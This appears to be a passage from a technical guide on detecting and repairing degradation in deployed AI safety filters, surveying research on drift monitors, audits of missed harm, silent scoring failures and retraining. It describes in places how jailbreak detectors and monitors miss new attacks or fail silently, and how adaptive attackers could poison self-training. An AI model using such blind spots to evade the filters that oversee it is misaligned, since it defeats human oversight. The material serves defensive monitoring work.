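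Other papers compare rules with learned filters instead of combining them. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that a scanner using YARA, a pattern-matching tool, caught only 24.8% of prompt injections, which are instructions that try to make a model ignore its operator. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, says that learned classifiers generalise better to new attacks than rules do. A rule that catches few attacks could still help if the classifier misses those attacks, but neither paper shows whether it does.

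*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a layered system. A rule engine alone had a recall of 61.05% and a false-positive rate of 6.05%, while the full pipeline had a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. But the pipeline referred 68.5% of traffic for further review, so those rates don't describe final decisions to block or allow. The evaluation used one dataset and didn't compare the system with an outside detector. It also compared rules alone with the full pipeline, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding rules to a learned filter that already works.

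An operator can run the direct test on a labelled sample. In the first example, the rule raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.12%. If harmful and harmless scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, lowering the classifier's threshold to reach 0.12% would raise its true-positive rate from 90% to about 91%. The rule is therefore better than a lower threshold only if, in every 1,000 harmful exchanges, it catches at least about nine that the classifier misses. It catches 30 if its errors are independent of the classifier's. A rule that fails this test on old data may still be worth adding during a new attack, because the sample won't contain that attack yet.

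## How can a deployer tell that a filter is getting worse?

A deployed filter doesn't record its own mistakes. Users may complain when it blocks them by mistake, but a harmful exchange it misses passes along with the harmless ones, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. Only a reviewer can supply the correct label, and that happens days or weeks later, if at all. Deployers therefore rely on indirect signals, most of which change with the traffic as well as with the filter's accuracy.

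The number of flags is the easiest signal to collect. The table shows three changes to the service from the first section, which handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Per day | Flags | Share of flags that are correct | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | about 1,095 | 8.7% | 5 |
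| False-positive rate doubles | about 2,095 | 4.5% | 5 |
| True-positive rate falls to 50% | about 1,050 | 4.8% | 50 |
| Harmful traffic falls from 100 to 53 | about 1,050 | 4.8% | 3 |

An operator would notice the doubled false-positive rate within hours. But when the true-positive rate falls to 50%, ten times as much harm gets through, while the number of flags falls by only 4%, from 1,095 to 1,050 a day. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size by about 33 (its square root), so a fall of 45 on one day would not stand out.

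A few weeks of data would reveal the fall but not its cause, because the last two rows have the same number of flags and the same share of correct flags. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the number of flags doesn't change if a new kind of harmful request arrives and the filter passes all of it.

### Appeals, confidence and second opinions

Appeals from blocked users are evidence about false positives. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 users a day and 2% of them appeal, the service receives 20 justified appeals a day, and 40 after the false-positive rate doubles. The number also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Appeals provide almost no evidence about missed harm, because someone who gets an answer to a harmful request has no reason to report it.

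A deployer can check the filter's confidence on every exchange, but filters often give missed harm a confident "safe" score. Sandoval and Topcu tried to pick out the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had passed. On one dataset, they found 70% of these items using the filter's internal activations, but only 22% using its confidence score.

They also tested a monitor that counts low-confidence items. It raised a false alarm on all 90 test streams in which nothing had changed, because low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the data used to set its threshold and 7.3% of the test traffic. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 8 of 90 streams, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold.

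A second filter can find mistakes that the first one makes with high confidence. Suppose the first filter passes a million exchanges, 5 of them harmful, and the second flags 3 of those 5 and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers who read every exchange that only the second filter flags would find one harmful exchange in about every 330, compared with one in 200,000 among all passed exchanges. They would never see harm that both filters pass, so agreement between filters with similar weaknesses is weak evidence that an exchange is harmless. They also couldn't tell from a rise in disagreement alone which filter has become worse.

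### Comparing scores and inputs with a reference

A monitor can compare the full distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is

D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

where F_ref(x) is the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_new(x) is the same share for recent scores. If 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.3, the gap at that point is 0.2. D is the largest gap anywhere, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap.

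*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or mixed-language prompts. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

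All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off none. Of the 800 streams, 694 (86.8%) met both conditions. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 items. Average delays ranged from 24 to 94 items depending on the classifier and the kind of prompt, so engineers probably need to tune the monitor for each filter.

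The task was easier than detecting a loss of accuracy, because the prompts before the change were all harmless and those after it were mostly harmful. A perfect filter would score the two groups very differently and quickly set off the alarm. If a filter scored harmful prompts exactly like harmless ones, it would miss all of them and D would barely move. Leong acknowledges that the test measures whether the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the software had cut the harmful passage out of 200 of the 300 texts, and the alarm still went off.

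A large service would get many false alarms. Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams that contained no change set off an alarm. A service with a million exchanges a day handles 2,000 streams of that length, so at those rates it would have 40 to 190 false alarms daily. To avoid this, an operator would have to set the threshold for a much longer stream or monitor only a sample.

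The streams without a change also came from a single collection of harmless prompts. Leong then ran one classifier on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, but the sample will become less representative as the traffic changes. The test may understate the problem, because Leong had first removed every prompt the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

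Changes in how a filter scores rare harm have almost no effect on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) monitor, which tracks D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. If all 100 harmful exchanges in a day's traffic of 1,000,000 suddenly received low scores, D would change by at most 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. The alarm thresholds for D in one of Leong's experiments were far larger, at 0.187 and 0.292.

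Other methods add up small changes over time. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their usual level plus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. In a simulation, Leong looked for the smallest share of changed items that each method detected in at least 80% of streams. This was 20% for the KS monitor and 4% for CUSUM, though CUSUM took about 930 items to detect the change. Even 4% is 400 times the prevalence of harm on the example service. In two runs on mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 100% in one and 6.6% in the other, and Leong makes no claim about its reliability there.

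A monitor can also compare the inputs themselves, using the numbers with which a model represents each text. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how similar recent items are to each other and to the reference items:

MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn)

The x are the m recent items and the y are the n reference items, and the first two sums leave out pairs of an item with itself. The similarity of two items is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity falls.

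MMD² is the average similarity among recent items, plus the average similarity among reference items, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so MMD² is close to 0.

Leong's MMD monitor detected the change in all 120 streams tested, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 10% depending on the classifier. But it is sensitive to any change in the inputs, including the many that do no harm, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the filter is getting worse. After a model update, an operator can avoid this ambiguity by running the same stored prompts through the old and new models, as the estimated-rate check does. This isn't possible with new traffic, which has no matching set of old prompts.

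### DriftGuard's five monitors

Xin and colleagues designed DriftGuard to detect changes that a comparison of all the text would miss. It runs five monitors on a toxicity classifier and updates the classifier if any of them exceeds its threshold:

- The text monitor compares how often short sequences of characters occur, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.
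- The identity-harm monitor tracks the share of comments that annotators have labelled as attacks on a person's identity, such as race or religion.
- The uncertainty monitor tracks average entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.
- The toxic-risk monitor tracks the average of p.
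- The false-negative-risk monitor tracks the share of all comments that are toxic and that the classifier misses.

Xin and colleagues tested the monitors on two shifts. In the first, they trained the classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and applied it to comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on a different set of toxic comments and applied it to DynaHate, hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. Each figure in the table is a distance or a change from the reference data, and bold type marks an alarm.

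| Monitor | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity harm | 0.005 | **+0.033** | no annotations |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Toxic risk | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| False-negative risk | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

The text monitor stayed below its threshold in both tests. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring only the overall text is not enough. The DynaHate result depends on their choice of threshold, since a threshold of 0.25 would have produced an alarm. The Civil Comments result is stronger evidence, because the text hardly changed while the classifier missed more toxic comments.

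However, the two monitors that raised an alarm on Civil Comments both used human labels, and the three that could have run on unlabelled traffic raised no alarm. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the missing labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words, but they did not test these substitutes. They also report no false-alarm rate for traffic that has not changed. That rate matters because a false alarm from any one of the five monitors is enough to trigger a rule that responds to any of them.

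After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, most of which the current version finds difficult:

- 280 toxic comments with low toxicity scores, which the classifier is likely to miss
- 200 toxic comments that attack someone's identity and that it is likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments with high toxicity scores
- 120 comments with high entropy

If a group is too small, DriftGuard makes up the difference with other high-ranked examples. Sorting comments into the first three groups requires their true labels, so DriftGuard needs labels to choose its training data as well as to detect the problem.

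The next table compares this selection with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless. The "missed" columns show the toxic comments that the classifier passed, as a share of all comments.

| Update | Civil Comments, recall | Civil Comments, missed | DynaHate, recall | DynaHate, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8453 | 7.73% | 0.7107 | 15.94% |
| 800 random examples | 0.8501 | 4.99% | 0.8171 | 7.87% |
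| 800 difficult examples | 0.8777 | 6.11% | 0.8523 | 8.13% |

The figures for random examples are inconsistent with the other two rows. The share of comments missed should equal the share that are toxic multiplied by (1 − recall). The random row therefore implies that 33% of the Civil Comments test set and 43% of DynaHate were toxic, while the other two rows imply 50% and 55%. All three rows are supposed to describe the same comments, so the comparison between difficult and random examples is unreliable.

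The evidence that updating the classifier helps is stronger for Civil Comments than for DynaHate. The published accuracies imply that recall improved on Civil Comments while the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21% to 22%. On DynaHate, that share rose from about 63% to 71%. Part of the rise in recall on DynaHate may also come from how the thresholds were chosen. Xin and colleagues aimed for a recall of 0.85 throughout, but chose the original classifier's threshold on old data and the updated classifiers' thresholds on new data. They did not test the original classifier with a new threshold.

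### Estimating errors from the filter's activations

Sandoval and Topcu tried to estimate a filter's errors without labelling live traffic. They trained one probe to estimate the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong and another to do the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Because the first probe covers only missed harm and the second only false flags, they can learn different warning signs.

If the first probe's probabilities are accurate, their average over the passed exchanges equals the share of those exchanges that are harmful. For example, if four passed exchanges have probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 of being harmful, the estimate is 6%. But the operator needs these probabilities when the traffic changes, and they may then be inaccurate because the probes learned from old labelled data.

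The probabilities would also have to be extremely accurate to measure rare harm. On the test data, they were off by an average of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, but only 0.0005% of passed exchanges on the example service are harmful.

The probes are more useful for raising alarms. In a test with Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added items from a category of harm that the probes had never seen, until they made up 30% of traffic. The classifier missed harmful items in all ten categories tested, so this test is closer to a real loss of accuracy than Leong's. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of arriving items. By then, about 420 items from that category had arrived.

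A KS monitor on the filter's ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, typically at 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 streams without a change, while the probes raised 14. The probes are therefore useful mainly because they can correct some of the filter's verdicts and because engineers can retrain them when an alarm calls for a repair.

In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another and added each to the reference data after repairing the probes. Two of the later categories never set off an alarm. By that point, items from earlier categories made up 43% of the reference data in one case and 54% in the other, so additional harmful traffic no longer looked unusual. Reviewers labelled items only after an alarm, so nobody could tell how much harm the filter had missed. Audits on a fixed schedule would have supplied labels even without an alarm.

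### Auditing the passed traffic

In an audit, reviewers label a sample of exchanges. The false-positive rate is easy to estimate this way because the service produces only about 1,095 flags a day. If 182 of 200 randomly chosen flags are wrong, then about 91% of all flags are wrong, or roughly 1,000 a day.

Missed harm is much harder to find. Each day 998,905 exchanges pass, and 5 of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of including any of those 5. If the reviewers find none, the 3/n rule from the discussion of hand-written rules gives an upper limit for the miss rate, at 95% confidence, of

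3/10,000 = 0.0003, or 300 per million

The filter might therefore be missing as many as 300 harmful exchanges a day. It catches 95 a day, so its true-positive rate could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. If the filter then got much worse and missed 50 a day, there would still be a 60% chance that an audit of the same size would turn up none of them. Reviewers would have to label 600,000 exchanges without finding any harm to bring the upper limit down to 5 per million.

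Reviewers can find more with the same number of labels if they concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the operator divides the passed traffic into three bands by score:

| Score band | Exchanges | Missed harm | Labels | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
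| Low | 978,905 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.004 | about 245 |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. Reviewers label 4,000 of the 18,000 exchanges in the middle band, so each harmful one they find stands for 18,000/4,000 = 4.5. The estimated total is

missed harm = Σ (exchanges in band) × (harmful found in band) / (labels in band)

On average this gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the correct number. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for online platforms. It explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgment. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a more general version, in which each item can have its own chance of selection. Each item is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its share of the traffic divided by its share of the sampling probability. Every item needs some chance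 of selection, because weighting can't correct for traffic that reviewers never see.

Under the three-band plan, the audit finds about three harmful exchanges a day instead of one every 20 days. If the filter starts missing 50 a day, in the same proportions across the bands, reviewers will find about 32 of them, and the operator will know within a day that the filter has got worse.

The estimate of the total improves much less, with its standard deviation falling from about 22 exchanges to 16. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single missed exchange in the low band. On most days reviewers don't find that exchange, so the estimate is too low. About once in 245 days they do find it, and the estimate jumps by 245.

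The method works better when harm is less rare and the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a text classifier with a recall of 0.950. Recall estimates from random sampling had a standard deviation of 0.034, and sampling 60 items from each of ten score bands reduced that to 0.014.

The main weakness of sampling by score is that it can easily overlook harm the filter confidently passes. Suppose the 45 additional misses all fall in the low band, perhaps because attackers have found a new tactic. The three-band audit then has a 17% chance of finding any of the 46 harmful exchanges there. A simple random sample would have a 37% chance, because more of its labels go to low-scoring exchanges. If the audit found no harm in the low band, the filter could still be missing up to about 730 harmful exchanges a day there.

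The operator can reduce this problem by using a second model's scores to form the bands, since that model may give a high score to something the filter missed. Reviewers should still label some randomly chosen exchanges, in case both models miss the same harm.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more than usual in such an audit because each exchange sampled from the low band represents 245. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, the 4,000 labels in that band will include about four errors, and the audit will overstate the number of missed harmful exchanges by nearly 1,000. A second reviewer should check every exchange labeled harmful before anyone calculates the total.

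Newer methods are designed to get more information from each label. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes sampling by bands as less effective than giving each item its own probability of being sampled, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with labels from a language model. In its test on a question-answering system, the added labels considerably shortened the time to an alarm, and labels from more accurate models shortened it further. Errors in that test were far more common than missed harm on the example service, so the gain for a safety filter could be smaller.

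### When the monitor itself fails silently

The signals described so far are useful only if the filter or monitor has produced a real score. Leong found that a reasoning model used for scoring can fail to produce one. To save money, an operator may limit the number of tokens the model writes, including its hidden reasoning. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty, and software that needs a number may fill in a default score.

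With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones perfectly.

Leong's software made this mistake in an earlier test. It read empty replies as a score of 1.0, or "unsafe", so several models seemed to flag everything. Someone would probably notice that default quickly. If the default were "safe", the filter would pass every exchange the model failed to score, with no error message. The second case is hypothetical, and Leong has no data on how many deployed systems work that way.

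A test with simple prompts might not reveal the problem. For o3, Leong fitted the share of valid replies at a limit of T tokens with the curve

share valid = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

where T₅₀ is the limit at which half the replies are valid and k determines how steeply the curve rises. For simple harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 and k was 0.173. For a set of harmful prompts, T₅₀ was 117 and k was 0.047. At a limit of 60 tokens, the curves give valid scores for 92% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the harmful ones. The two sets also differed in length and content, so harmfulness may not be the reason for the gap.

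Leong found another silent failure in a method for responding to alarms. Conformal prediction uses past labelled examples to decide when a classifier's verdict is too uncertain to use. After an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to the past examples that most resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the software that measured this resemblance rated every old example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. The adjustment therefore did almost nothing, and the system reported no error.

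Operators can count empty replies separately and treat each one as a failure instead of a score. They can also send known harmful prompts through the live system every few minutes and check that it blocks them. Those prompts should be as long and complicated as the hardest real ones, because a monitor that has stopped scoring most harmful traffic may still return a valid score for a short test prompt.

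## When should a filter be recalibrated, patched or retrained?

A failed audit is good evidence that a filter has got worse, but the right repair depends on the cause. Some repairs take minutes and others take weeks, and each works only on certain faults. For example, changing the threshold can't fix a filter that gives a new kind of attack a lower score than ordinary homework questions.

### Repairs in order of cost

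| Repair | What it requires | Fault it fixes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Representative harmless items | Scores have moved, but harmful items still rank above harmless ones | Harmful items that rank below harmless ones |
| Add a rule or a stored example | One or a few examples | A particular phrase, link or known attack gets through | The same harm in very different words |
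| Refit a small layer | Hundreds of labelled items | The filter's activations separate harmful from harmless items, but its final step uses them badly | Distinctions that the activations don't contain |
| Fine-tune the filter | Hundreds or thousands of examples | A new style of attack or a new category of harm | Wrong labels in the original training data |
| Retrain from the start | The whole training set, with corrected labels | A rewritten policy, or mistakes the filter learned from bad labels | Anything the new training set lacks |

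Fine-tuning continues training from the filter's current parameters, usually on a fairly small set of new examples, while full retraining starts again from the original language model and uses the complete training set.

A fresh labelled sample can narrow down the fault. Suppose a filter used to catch 95% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and now catches 70% at a rate of 0.02%. Engineers lower the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1% again. If the filter then catches about 95% of harmful exchanges, its scores had shifted down together, as they often do after a model update, and it needs no further repair. If it catches only 75%, it has become worse at scoring harmful exchanges above harmless ones, and no threshold will restore the old performance.

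The engineers then read the misses. If most of them contain the same fraudulent link, a rule will stop those. If they share a subject or a style but no fixed string, the filter needs retraining, although a rule may stop some of them in the meantime.

### Refitting a small layer

Sandoval and Topcu studied how much a deployer can fix without changing the classifier. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, attaches the previous section's two probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, to an existing filter. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more than 50% likely to be wrong, the system reverses it.

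A single estimate for both kinds of verdict can be misleading. Suppose that at some score, 90% of safe verdicts and 60% of unsafe verdicts are correct, and 80% of the items with that score have safe verdicts. A calibration that ignores the verdict gives every item the average:

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

This is 6 points too low for safe verdicts and 24 points too high for unsafe ones. In practice, separate probes mattered much more than separate calibrations. In all 60 of Sandoval and Topcu's comparisons, across three classifiers and two datasets, separate probes agreed with the deployer's policy more often than a shared one did.

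Reversing verdicts recovered between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and rose in the other three. In the worst case it rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that would mean about 70,000 more wrong refusals daily.

The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applied the written policy and agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. Probes trained on a model's judgments can also learn its mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against the human labels instead, the corrections lowered agreement in two of the six combinations.

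The same probes can be refitted when traffic changes. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of drift, using ten categories of harm and ten random seeds, with Llama-Guard-3 as the filter:

1. They gradually added a new category of harm until the monitor gave an alarm, as in the test described in the previous section.
2. They labelled 300 items from the changed traffic and refitted the probes.
3. They tested the new probes on another 300 labelled items, and accepted them if recall and the false-positive rate were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift.
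4. If the probes failed, they added 300 labels and tried again, up to four attempts in all. After a fourth failure, the procedure called for fine-tuning the classifier.

The refitted probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels, including the 300 for the test. When Sandoval and Topcu let the audits grow until the data ran out, at 1,817 to 3,720 labels, the probes passed in 87 episodes.

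Many of these filters probably didn't need much repair. In one deployment, recall before the drift was 81%, so the pass mark was 76%. In the episodes where repair succeeded, median recall was already 79% beforehand. The accepted probes raised recall in 44 of the 79 cases, left it the same in 27 and lowered it in 8.

Larger audits explain only part of the increase from 79 to 87 passing episodes. Of the 21 episodes that had failed, 11 now passed, but five of those used no more labels than the original limit allowed. Three episodes that had passed now failed. The test was also imprecise. One 300-item test had only 47 harmful items, so each one changed recall by about 2 points.

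Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier in one episode, after thirteen audits had failed. They used 480 of the labelled items, and each training run took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the results on 3,420 other items.

| System | Recall | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier, refitted probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
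| Fine-tuned classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier, refitted probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning alone caught more harm but blocked more harmless items. With refitted probes, the fine-tuned classifier was barely better than the original. On a larger test, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard, so Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

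All of these attacks were simulated by adding categories from a public dataset on a fixed schedule, so nobody was reacting to the filter. Harm was also far more common when the monitor gave an alarm than it is in most real traffic. On a service where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, labeling 300 randomly chosen exchanges would almost certainly turn up no harmful ones, so the deployer would have to find or generate harmful examples before refitting anything.

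### Patching from a few examples

In 2024, Peng and colleagues compared repairs that require different amounts of resources. Besides the text patterns and fine-tuning described earlier, they tested showing the filter the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt, training a small classifier on text embeddings, and adding a protective passage to the user's prompt. None of these three did as well as fine-tuning, and the embedding classifier, like the text patterns, was much less effective against new variants.

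The success of fine-tuning depended heavily on generated variations of the observed attacks. With one observed attack from each family and no variations, about 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned filter. With 1,000 attempts per family to generate variations, this fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues reset the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate at the old level, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more overall.

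Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that someone could identify successful attacks after the answers had gone out. They also warn that rapid repair may not be enough where a single answer can do serious harm.

Later systems automated more of the work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike its training data and uses them to update a small set of weights in a classifier with 137 million parameters. But a new kind of harm can appear in perfectly ordinary wording. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at Sangfor Technologies that is also meant to handle such cases:

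1. Security staff confirm a new threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, all the harmless items are on the same topic. For example, requests for help with gambling appear alongside requests for advice on avoiding it, so the filter can't succeed by recognising the topic.
3. Software checks the labels and concentrates the training set on the kinds of mistake that the deployed filter makes.
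4. The system fine-tunes the filter, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and decides from the results whether it needs more training.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Ming and colleagues report that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. These figures come from the company whose product it is. An update starts only after staff have confirmed the threat.

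To find threats that nobody has reported, the system also measures how unusual each conversation is:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 most similar training items

If the ten similarities average 0.6, the novelty score is 0.4. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training items' scores, groups similar ones, and sends a group to staff once it has 30 members. Grouping saves staff from reading every odd conversation, but it delays the discovery of rare harm, because a new kind of request that arrived once a day would take a month to form a group of 30.

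### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Human labels are often the most expensive part of retraining. Self-training avoids them by treating the filter's own classifications of new traffic as correct labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works for detecting jailbreaks.

Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

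They then updated the detector every week:

1. The current detector labelled all of the week's prompts.
2. Piet and colleagues added those prompts, with the detector's labels, to the training data.
3. They retrained the detector on all the data collected so far and used it for the following week.

Another version used correct human labels at every update. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both retrained versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. The next table shows the results at a false-positive rate of 1% for different amounts of starting data, retraining intervals and models.

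| Setting | No retraining | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of starting data, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week of starting data, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
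| One month, weekly, smaller language model | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| One month, weekly, only the final layer retrained | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

With one week of starting data, self-training did slightly worse than no retraining. This is weak evidence of harm, because Piet and colleagues ran the one-week tests only once, and the unchanged detector's result varied by about 2 points in repeated runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, self-training caught more jailbreaks than no retraining (97.3% against 95.5%). Self-training was more clearly worse than retraining with human labels, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate compared with 0.2%.

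In the last row, retraining only the final layer worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model when the labels were correct, but not when they came from the detector. This matters for the order of repairs, because a deployer with good labels may need less computation than one without them.

Self-training, in which a filter is retrained on its own labels, can either correct mistakes or reinforce them. As a simplified example, suppose a new tactic appears and the filter flags 80% of attempts that use it. Those attempts are then labeled "harmful" in the new training data. If the retrained filter gives all similar prompts the majority label, it will catch nearly all of them. But if the filter flags only 40% at first, the majority label is "harmless", and the retrained filter will miss even more. Real classifiers also use what they learned from other prompts, so the tipping point needn't be exactly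 half.

Piet and colleagues attribute their success to slow drift, which kept each week's jailbreaks similar to earlier ones. They also tried to save computation by retraining on only the prompts the detector was least certain about. Using the most uncertain half reduced recall from 99.8% to 97.8%, probably because the detector's own labels are least reliable on those prompts. DriftGuard also focused on difficult examples, but used their true labels.

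The dataset may make self-training look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 reusable templates on a website where people voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day, half by total votes and half by how fast the votes were rising, and combined them with different harmful requests. A popular template therefore appears many times, and a detector that recognises it once gets many chances to learn it. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from a collection of forum posts, which the researchers relabelled because the original labels were too inaccurate.

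Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who did adapt would look for prompts that the detector labels harmless, and self-training would then add those prompts to the training data with the wrong label. The experiment is good evidence that self-training works under slow drift when the starting filter is well trained, but not that it works against people trying to get past that particular filter.

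### Checking what a jailbreak does

Self-training can't correct a filter that confidently passes a completely new attack. Piet and colleagues therefore designed a second system, active monitoring, which judges a suspected jailbreak by its effect on a model:

1. A moderation filter checks the watched model's response. If the response is harmless, the check ends there.
2. A language model separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
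3. The system combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

The last two steps distinguish a reusable jailbreak from a single harmful request that the model happened to answer. If the model keeps answering the original request or refuses the new ones, the responses won't cover many kinds of harm.

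Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks because it isn't designed to detect failed ones. The self-trained detector did better on both measures. But on two kinds of automatically generated attack that weren't in the dataset, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

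Active monitoring needs no labels or training of its own, but it relies on a moderation filter that can make mistakes. It may also miss a jailbreak that works on the monitored model but not on the small model used for testing. Piet and colleagues consider it better suited to finding new threats for analysts than to retraining a filter automatically. Once analysts confirm a new attack, they can add correctly labelled examples to the detector's training data.

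### What an update can damage

Training on new examples can make a filter worse at its old tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The reason is visible in a linear probe. One training step on a new example changes the score z of an old item by

change in z = η × (y − p) × (x_new · x_old)

Here η is the step size, y is the new example's label (1 for harmful), p is the probability the probe gave it, and the last term measures how much the two items' activations have in common. Suppose η is 0.1, p is 0.1 and the last term is 20. A harmful new example then raises the old item's z by 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8. If the old item was harmless and had a z of −3, its score rises from 0.05 to 0.23, although its label is unchanged.

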